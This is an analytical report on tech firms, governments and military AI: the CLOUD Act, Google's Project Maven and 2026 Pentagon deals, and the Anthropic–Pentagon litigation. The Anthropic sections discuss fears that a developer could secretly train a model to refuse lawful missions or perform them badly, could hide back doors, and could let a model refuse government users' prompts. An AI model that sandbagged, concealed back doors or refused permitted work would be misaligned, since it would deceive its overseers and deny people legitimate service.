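The CLOUD Act does not appear to be the law Microsoft wanted, although the company had been asking Congress to act for years. In 2014 it had backed the LEADS Act, a bill under which an American warrant could have reached emails stored abroad only if they belonged to an American citizen or resident. The CLOUD Act has no such limit, so foreign customers, whom the 2016 ruling had mostly protected, lost that protection under a law Microsoft endorsed.

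In return, the Act gave Microsoft a procedure for objecting and gave governments a way to settle conflicts in advance. Microsoft could not have won either from a judge. It also had reason to fear the Supreme Court, since half the appeals judges who voted on rehearing had wanted to reconsider its victory, and Lynch had supported that victory without enthusiasm. If Microsoft had lost there, the government would have gained the same power without making any concessions. The statute as a whole can fairly be called a compromise, but the government conceded very little on access to foreigners' data.

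The case also shows little about independent loyalty. Microsoft spent years in litigation to protect customers abroad, but it also needed their trust, and the contempt finding was a formality.

### What Microsoft could promise Europe

European governments kept moving their work onto American cloud services, and the question of who could reach their data became more pressing when Trump returned to office in 2025. In Brussels that April, Smith promised that if any government ordered Microsoft to suspend its cloud services in Europe, the company would contest the order by every legal means available, including in court. It would write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost.

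In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France. The lead senator asked whether he could guarantee, under oath, that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. He explained that Microsoft challenges requests it considers unfounded and tries to redirect investigators to the customer.

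His answer accurately described the CLOUD Act. Microsoft's record in the Ireland case makes a promise to object believable, but the company cannot guarantee that it would win. After a final order, it would have to hand over the data or break US law. Keeping the data in Europe, as Microsoft by then did for most of its European business customers, does not change this as long as the company controls it.

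### The prosecutor's email

By the time Carniaux testified, Europeans also worried that the United States could make a company cut off their service. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies that provide services to a person under sanctions risk heavy penalties. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

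Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. But it acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to it. It remains unclear whether Microsoft cut Khan off, the court did so to keep its other services, or they decided on it together. In neither account did the whole court lose its email, although Europeans often tell the story that way. In IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting, an executive at the German firm T-Systems refers to the court itself losing access to Microsoft's services.

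Even by Microsoft's account, a foreign official lost his work email because an American president had sanctioned him, and there was no lawsuit like the one over the Dublin emails. The company later told the *New York Times* that it had changed its policies and had not suspended the accounts of four of the court's judges when the United States sanctioned them in June. If so, it had become more willing to resist. The court nevertheless confirmed in autumn 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative.

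### European governments in 2026

Some European governments have started to buy on the assumption that an American company's promises are not enough. In April 2026 the European Commission awarded cloud contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four groups led by European companies, IT之家 reports. The Dutch government signed a framework agreement with StackIT, the German company that leads one of those groups. The Danish state railway, Swiss federal agencies and German public broadcasters have also put requirements about foreign control into their tenders.

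Some of these buyers still use American technology. One of the suppliers in the Commission's deal is S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales. It holds SecNumCloud, a French qualification that requires legal and technical safeguards against demands from outside the European Union.

In June the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set common criteria for how far a cloud service must be free of foreign control. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) describes a four-tier scheme and claims that no American provider could legally meet its standards because of the CLOUD Act. That may be too strong, since EconoTimes cites a progress report from the Council, which represents the member states, saying that the proposal should keep most of the market open to like-minded partners. The Council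 hopes for adoption in late 2027, so the details could still change.

The American government is trying to stop this. In July it gave its diplomats talking points against the idea that Washington holds a "kill switch" over American technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* connects them to the foreign backlash against the administration's efforts to control AI companies' models. On 23 November Secretary of State Rubio told diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign governments by 19 December. According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), the diplomats are to say that American law provides for judicial review, that many other countries claim similar powers, and that China's data laws offer no comparable right of appeal. The first two points are true, as the Ireland case showed, but they do not address the objection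 of a government that does not want an American judge to decide.

Microsoft has meanwhile begun to offer customers stronger protection than a promise to sue. *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said it would let partners in the European Union oversee its engineers' access to customers' systems. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) describes tools that give customers more control over their encryption keys and let them run AI systems disconnected from Microsoft's network. Oversight by a partner would not release Microsoft from an American order. But if only the customer holds the keys, or the data never leaves the customer's own machines, Microsoft has no readable data to hand over.

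## What did Google's withdrawal from Project Maven change?

Apple and Microsoft were resisting court orders, but Google faced no such order. It had competed for its part in Project Maven, won it and kept it quiet. Its managers then gave up the work because thousands of employees objected.

### Finding objects in drone video

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than the military's analysts could watch. That April the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, set up a small team to automate some of the watching, starting with footage from the war against Islamic State. In the founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work wrote that the Pentagon had to adopt AI much faster "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors".

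Maven's first product was computer vision software that looked for 38 classes of object in footage and flagged possible matches for an analyst to check. By the end of 2017, people had labelled the objects in about 150,000 images, which developers used to train the software. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He also said that AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat any time soon, and that the Pentagon could build such systems only with commercial partners. Analysts were using the software against Islamic State by December, although defence programmes usually take years to reach a battlefield, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out.

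### What Google supplied and hoped to earn

Google signed its Project Maven contract in September 2017. The public learned of it in March 2018 from Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A Google spokesperson told them the company was providing tools from TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified footage. The spokesperson said the results went to a human reviewer and were "for non-offensive uses only".

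Google did more than supply free software. An internal timeline obtained by the news site The Intercept records that the general directing Maven met 50 members of Google's project team (*Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow*, 2018). Some staff visited an air base to meet the analysts who would test the product, and engineers kept improving it with the military's help. The "non-offensive" label also made the work sound further from combat than it was. Nothing Google built would fire a weapon, but the Pentagon had asked bidders for software that would help it aim bombing strikes, according to The Intercept (2018).

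Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Aileen Black, of the company's defence sales team, had put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and said that spending was budgeted at $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be the revenue Google expected, though Black may have meant the budget for all of Maven. The Pentagon requested that amount for the whole programme for the 2021 fiscal year.

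Google's managers were interested in much more than the first contract. Unlike Google, Amazon and Microsoft already sold the government cloud services that could hold secret data. Black wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless". She also connected Maven to the Pentagon's planned move to cloud computing, apparently meaning JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

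Google's managers knew the work might be unpopular. Google held the contract through another company, ECS Federal, on terms that prevented either side from announcing it alone. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief AI scientist, warned her colleagues that military AI would be "red meat to the media".

### How the employees won

When staff found out about Maven, Greene assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Many were not satisfied, and in April they published an open letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints the full text. They replied to Greene that once the software was delivered, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks.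 They rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." They also argued that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit.

About 3,000 people had signed the letter when it came out, and more than 4,000 had by June, roughly one in twenty of the parent company's employees. Some employees had begun to resign by mid-May (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*), and about a dozen eventually did. More than 700 academics signed a letter of support, in which they warned that the technology was "poised to become a basis for automated target recognition" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Int'l Committee for Robot Arms Control writes letter*).

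On 1 June Greene told the cloud division that Google would let the contract lapse when it ended in March 2019. *New York Times* reporters Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, wrote that the company hoped to "head off a rebellion". Accounts differ on how much she promised. According to an email among the protesters, reported in Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), she said Google would not pursue similar Pentagon contracts. People who described the meeting to The Intercept said the company had not committed to giving up other military AI work.

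The employees had no vote on the contract, but Google could not easily replace them. Skilled machine-learning engineers were scarce in 2018 and any competitor would have hired them, so the letter's remark about recruitment was also a threat. The Pentagon did not punish Google, which gave nine months' notice and left when its contract ended.

### The principles

A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not pursue weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". He said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) called the Maven decision a response to internal protest, but the employees had asked for a broader ban. Their term, "warfare technology", would cover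 software that finds trucks for a bomber to hit, whereas a company could argue that such software was neither a weapon nor improper surveillance. A Google representative told The Verge that the principles might technically have allowed Maven, but that the project was too close for comfort and Google would not have taken it on under them. The promise therefore depended on how managers interpreted it, and they could also change it.

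At first Google read its AI principles strictly. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. It also admitted that it lacked some of the necessary certifications, so it may have given up a contract it had little chance of winning.

### The Pentagon's complaint

Defence officials thought the protesters had considered only the harm Maven might do. Work, who had left the Pentagon by then, accepted that Maven's analysis might contribute to a lethal strike. But he argued that it might also save hundreds of soldiers or civilians from an attack, and he criticised Google for opening an AI research centre in Beijing while withdrawing from Maven.

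General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the same comparison. He said he could not understand companies that sought business in China, where they would have to share their technology, but would not work with their own armed forces. In March 2019 he told a Senate committee that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, then said "indirect" might be too weak a word. Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military and was still helping the Pentagon in several areas.

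The charge of inconsistency was strong because in 2018 Google was also developing Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would have complied with state censorship. But the managers behind Dragonfly had wanted Maven too, and about 1,400 employees signed a letter objecting to Dragonfly, which Google later abandoned. Dunford's claim about military benefit was harder to assess, because officials inferred it from China's policy of passing civilian technology to its armed forces and did not publicly identify any Google research that those forces had received.

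They had better reason to worry about what might happen in an emergency. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, later described the dispute as an early warning, and thought it better to have had it then than on the verge of a conflict.

### Maven without Google

The Pentagon found replacements quickly. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work. Google had stopped building Maven's software, but its replacement would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, without Google's AI tools. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

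Amazon had some of Maven's computing work before Google left, and Anduril, a defence start-up, joined in 2018. Palantir, which makes software for combining and searching large collections of data, took over the central role and built what became the Maven Smart System. The system shows drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted communications and the positions of friendly forces on one map, and marks possible targets for an officer to approve or reject. It can then send the officer's decision directly to a weapon. In 2024 a senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

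American forces used Maven to narrow down targets for more than 85 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for the system from $480 million to $1.3 billion. More than 20,000 people were using it by then, and NATO had bought its own version.

In late 2024 the Pentagon also began adding Anthropic's Claude to Maven. Claude can summarise written intelligence and work with other data. When the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that Maven and Claude together had suggested, located and prioritised targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, Palantir's technology chief said that Maven was using models from OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and others.

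The academics were broadly right about where the technology was heading. A person still approves each target, as Cukor said one would, but software now proposes many of them. Google's departure may have slowed this shift a little. There is no sign that it prevented any strikes, and the company helped the Pentagon manage the handover.

### How the promise ended

Google kept its promise until after the Pentagon had replaced it on Maven, but it moved steadily back towards defence work. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google could fairly argue that general computing was not a weapon.

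Google's contract with a foreign government caused more trouble among its staff. In 2021, Google and Amazon agreed to provide Israel with cloud services in a $1.2 billion deal called Project Nimbus. The terms prevent either company from shutting off the services or denying them to particular Israeli government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Google has said that the deal is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence. After employees occupied Google offices in protest in April 2024, the company fired about 50 people.

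On 4 February 2025 Google removed the clauses on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. This was close to what Work and Dunford had been asking for. Later that year the Pentagon made Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, available to its three million personnel on unclassified networks.

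In February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports. But in April it was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks, where its staff would not be able to see how the military used it. OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026) collects mid-April reports that Google was asking for safeguards.

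On 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 18 senior staff, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse. They argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only by rejecting all classified work, because otherwise such uses might happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (Quartz, 2026). Google confirmed the deal the next day, according to The Next Web.

### What Google agreed to

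The contract permits "any lawful government purpose". This is an *all-lawful-uses clause*, like the one Anthropic had refused. Google has not published the text, but the news site The Information reported its main terms.

In Google's new AI deal with the Pentagon, the closest thing to a restriction is a sentence in which both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports this alongside another term, which denies Google any right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms, according to Axios'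 *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Lawyers doubted that the restriction could be enforced. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI said that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance that Google's lacked. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other terms might undermine the guarantee. The word "lawful" also gives less protection than it suggests, since American agencies can legally buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI.

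People outside the United States lost the most in written protections. Google's 2018 principles ruled out surveillance that broke international norms, whoever the subjects were, but the reported sentence in the 2026 contract covers only domestic surveillance.

Google said it was proud to be part of a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). On 1 May the Department of War named it among eight firms with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said he wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. Using several suppliers is ordinary good purchasing, but it also means that one company's refusal would have little effect.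 Google had also just seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic for refusing similar terms, a risk Google had not faced in 2018.

### What employees could still do

The 2026 letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total, although the company had more than doubled in size. That count may understate the opposition. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google never clearly announced it to them.

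Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, thought staff had lost much of their influence because layoffs had made them more cautious and managers believed AI might replace some engineers. She also said Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal discussion, and had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had used to organise.

Having senior allies did not help much either. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying to stop the agreement. He appealed to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic but did not prevent Google's deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls senior managers insisting the company would not give in. He had drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, which he says Google never evaluated.

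Turner had left by July. A Google director had resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). More DeepMind researchers left in October. *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes their worry that people cannot meaningfully supervise targeting at the speed AI makes possible. One of them was Sofia Liguori, an Italian engineer in London who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient. She objected to Google's contracts with both the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

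None of this is known to have changed the Pentagon agreement. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan hoped only that employees could use "the little leverage that exists" to make Google more open about it. Employees have had one success of that kind, when the company backed down over gagging former staff. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force it to do so.

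## What did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon, and what did the courts decide?

Anthropic refused an all-lawful-uses clause two months before Google signed one. President Trump and Secretary of War Hegseth responded with penalties, which Anthropic challenged in two courts, and the judges disagreed with each other.

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Its 59 pages set out the undisputed facts. Many of these come from sworn statements by Anthropic's executives, but the government had months to contradict them and mostly did not.

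### A supplier the Pentagon had trusted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic makes for national security customers and delivers through partner companies. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance. In June 2025 officials cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work, and in July the Pentagon signed its two-year agreement with Anthropic. A month later Anthropic arranged to offer Claude Gov to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch.

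Anthropic attached *usage limits* to this work, meaning contract terms that forbid a customer from using an AI developer's model in certain ways. It had loosened them for the Pentagon, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, lethal autonomous warfare could involve Claude identifying a target by itself, deciding that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launching the weapon. The Pentagon worked under both limits for about two years. Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's files before March 2026 that described Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

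### What Anthropic could control

Anthropic restrains the commercial version of Claude by training it to behave well, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity as it happens, and making customers accept a usage policy. The safeguards in Claude Gov are much weaker. They record risk scores for users' prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, which runs it on systems Anthropic cannot access, so Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself either. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it for use.

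The two limits therefore existed only in the contract. The Pentagon could have broken both without Anthropic knowing. If the company had found out, perhaps through a leak, it could have complained, sued or declined to renew the contract, but it could not have stopped the operation.

Training is different because its effects stay in the model after delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to follow what it calls a constitution, with principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. It has also made Claude unable to help with certain tasks, such as making biological weapons. A model trained this way might refuse something the contract allowed. The appeals court thought this possibility was very important, while Lin gave it little weight.

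### The negotiations

The Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, when the Pentagon first demanded a clause allowing all lawful uses of the model. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

Amodei mainly argued that Claude was unsuited to the two uses. He doubted its reliability in autonomous weapons. He also thought that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude might collect more of it than its user intended. In January he wrote that the proposals were based on Anthropic's knowledge of its models and were not an attempt to second-guess how the Pentagon ran its operations.

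Anthropic also objected on principle, telling the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The Pentagon could have tried to settle doubts about reliability by testing the model, but testing could not have resolved this objection.

On 9 January Hegseth had turned the dispute into general policy. In a memo with a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have given every other supplier a reason to ask for one.

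The argument was also becoming public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, including in democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Newspapers reported both sides' positions from anonymous sources and quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael both complained privately about the publicity.

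### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a statement the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. But he ended the meeting with his ultimatum, which would expire at 5 p.m. on 27 February.

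Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, made military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social, his social media platform, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

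A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The last part went much further than excluding Claude from weapons or military networks. A company making boots for the army could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails. Read literally, the order also covered Amazon and Google, which both have Pentagon contracts and provide Anthropic with computing power.

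Civilian agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received an internal instruction "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, the Department of Energy and others followed the next week.

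Hegseth then signed two formal designations on 3 March, under two different statutes, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Anthropic (2026) writes in its appeal brief that it did not receive one of the determinations until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days, by early September.

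### The Pentagon's reasons

The government's justification rests on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one working day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael argued that Anthropic had gone from a manageable negotiating problem to an unacceptable threat. He wrote that the company had insisted on limits stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in military operations, and used good-faith negotiations for its own publicity while behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that its leaders had questioned how the military was using Claude during an active operation.

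Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. He also worried that the company could hide biases or back doors in a model that nobody could fully inspect.

Explaining what he meant by an approval role, Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have intended this as flexibility, but an officer facing an incoming missile would understandably see it as giving the company a veto.

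It is harder to establish what concerns Anthropic raised about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's account of media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael thought the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin noted that the Pentagon's files did not show whether the unnamed executive was concerned about Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. There was no claim that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the penalties that the company did not object to it.

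In his own memo, Michael describes that use as "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, which weakens the episode as evidence that the two limits got in the way of an operation. It better supports his broader complaint that a supplier had started asking questions about a mission and commanders could not be sure what it would do next.

The case for excluding Anthropic can be made even if Claude has no secret off switch. A military that builds its planning around Claude will need newer versions, and Anthropic will decide how to train them. If the company believes that some lawful missions are wrong, it could train the next model to refuse them or perform them badly, and testers might not notice. The Pentagon could cancel its own contract, but other suppliers might still build Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon. It could reasonably decide not to depend on a company whose moral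 objections it could not predict.

That is a respectable argument for choosing another supplier, but it was less clear that the argument justified the rest of the government's response, or that the government believed it. On the morning of 4 March, after finding that Anthropic was an unacceptable security threat, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

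### Why two courts heard the dispute

The two designations have similar names and effects, but Congress provided for challenges to them in different courts. A company can challenge a designation under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which deals with the armed forces, in an ordinary federal trial court. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under section 4713 of Title 41, which deals with public contracts. Anthropic therefore filed one case in San Francisco and another in Washington on 9 March. The San Francisco case also covered the President's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

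On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic would "likely suffer some degree of irreparable harm", according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, but found the amount unclear. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed that harm against the risk of a court managing the Pentagon's AI purchases "during an active military conflict".

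### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August.

On free speech, she first asked whether Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial reason for the penalties. She relied on the government's own words, including Trump's and Hegseth's attacks on the company's rhetoric and ideology and Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's conduct in the press as one reason it was a risk. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had said nothing in public.

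The government argued that it would have acted even without Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the Pentagon acted only after the company rejected the contract term. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements, which would make little sense if it had wanted to silence him.

Lin was not persuaded, because the private emails had been respectful and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government had also told her that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If that was its concern, signing would not have spared the company the designation. She concluded that officials had been quietly trying to reach a deal while their superiors made a public example of the company.

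Courts give the government more freedom to react to the speech of its employees and contractors than to that of ordinary citizens, because it needs to get its work done. Lin decided that this extra freedom did not help the Pentagon. It had gone beyond ending a contract, as a customer might, and used state power to warn thousands of private companies to avoid Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional.

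Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by imposing the penalties before telling the company about the evidence against it or letting it reply. She thought this mattered in practice because Michael's main fear, that Anthropic could disable Claude during a battle, was based on a mistake about the technology that the company could have corrected. By the time she ruled, the government had stopped defending that claim and was relying on the risk from future models. Lin saw no emergency, because the Pentagon itself would decide whether to install those models.

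Her third main finding was that the Pentagon had misused section 3252. She wrote that the statute targets covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own rules required. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to the committees contained only a standard sentence saying that none were available. The rules also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

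The government conceded that the order forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic had no legal basis. Its lawyers suggested that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin replied that the order was plainly worded and that Hegseth had never withdrawn it.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action or had not taken part. But she set aside the section 3252 designation and decided that a permanent injunction should replace the temporary one.

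### The wording of the two statutes

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The rulings differ in large part because the statutes are worded differently.

| | Section 3252 (Title 10) | Section 4713 (Title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
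| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function or the information on it |
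| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of government information technology |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read the broader wording literally. He reasoned that Anthropic is a legal person and that, by training Claude to decline certain tasks, it manipulates how the product works and denies the user some of its functions. The majority was willing to assume that the company had "noble intentions", but thought these irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

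Anthropic insisted that it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority's argument did not depend on a back door. Katsas answered that the company shaped each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The judges had shown the same concern at the hearing in May, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

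The majority also pointed out that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing things government users wanted. In one example from the litigation, Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin had considered the same incident and thought it harmless because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, Anthropic had helped to fix the problem, and nobody had accused the company of malice. Those reasons are a good answer under a statute that requires malice or subversion, but under the majority's reading of section 4713, what matters is the refusal itself.

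Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should be read in light of the rest of its list, which begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and so should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked.

Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her warning is persuasive because every developer of advanced AI trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the definition could cover all these developers, and the Secretary would have great freedom to choose which to exclude.

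The text gives the majority a reasonable reply. Congress already had the narrower definition when it wrote the 2018 law, and it replaced "adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate", so the law should be read differently from the earlier definition. The law also restrains the Secretary in other ways, by requiring findings that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

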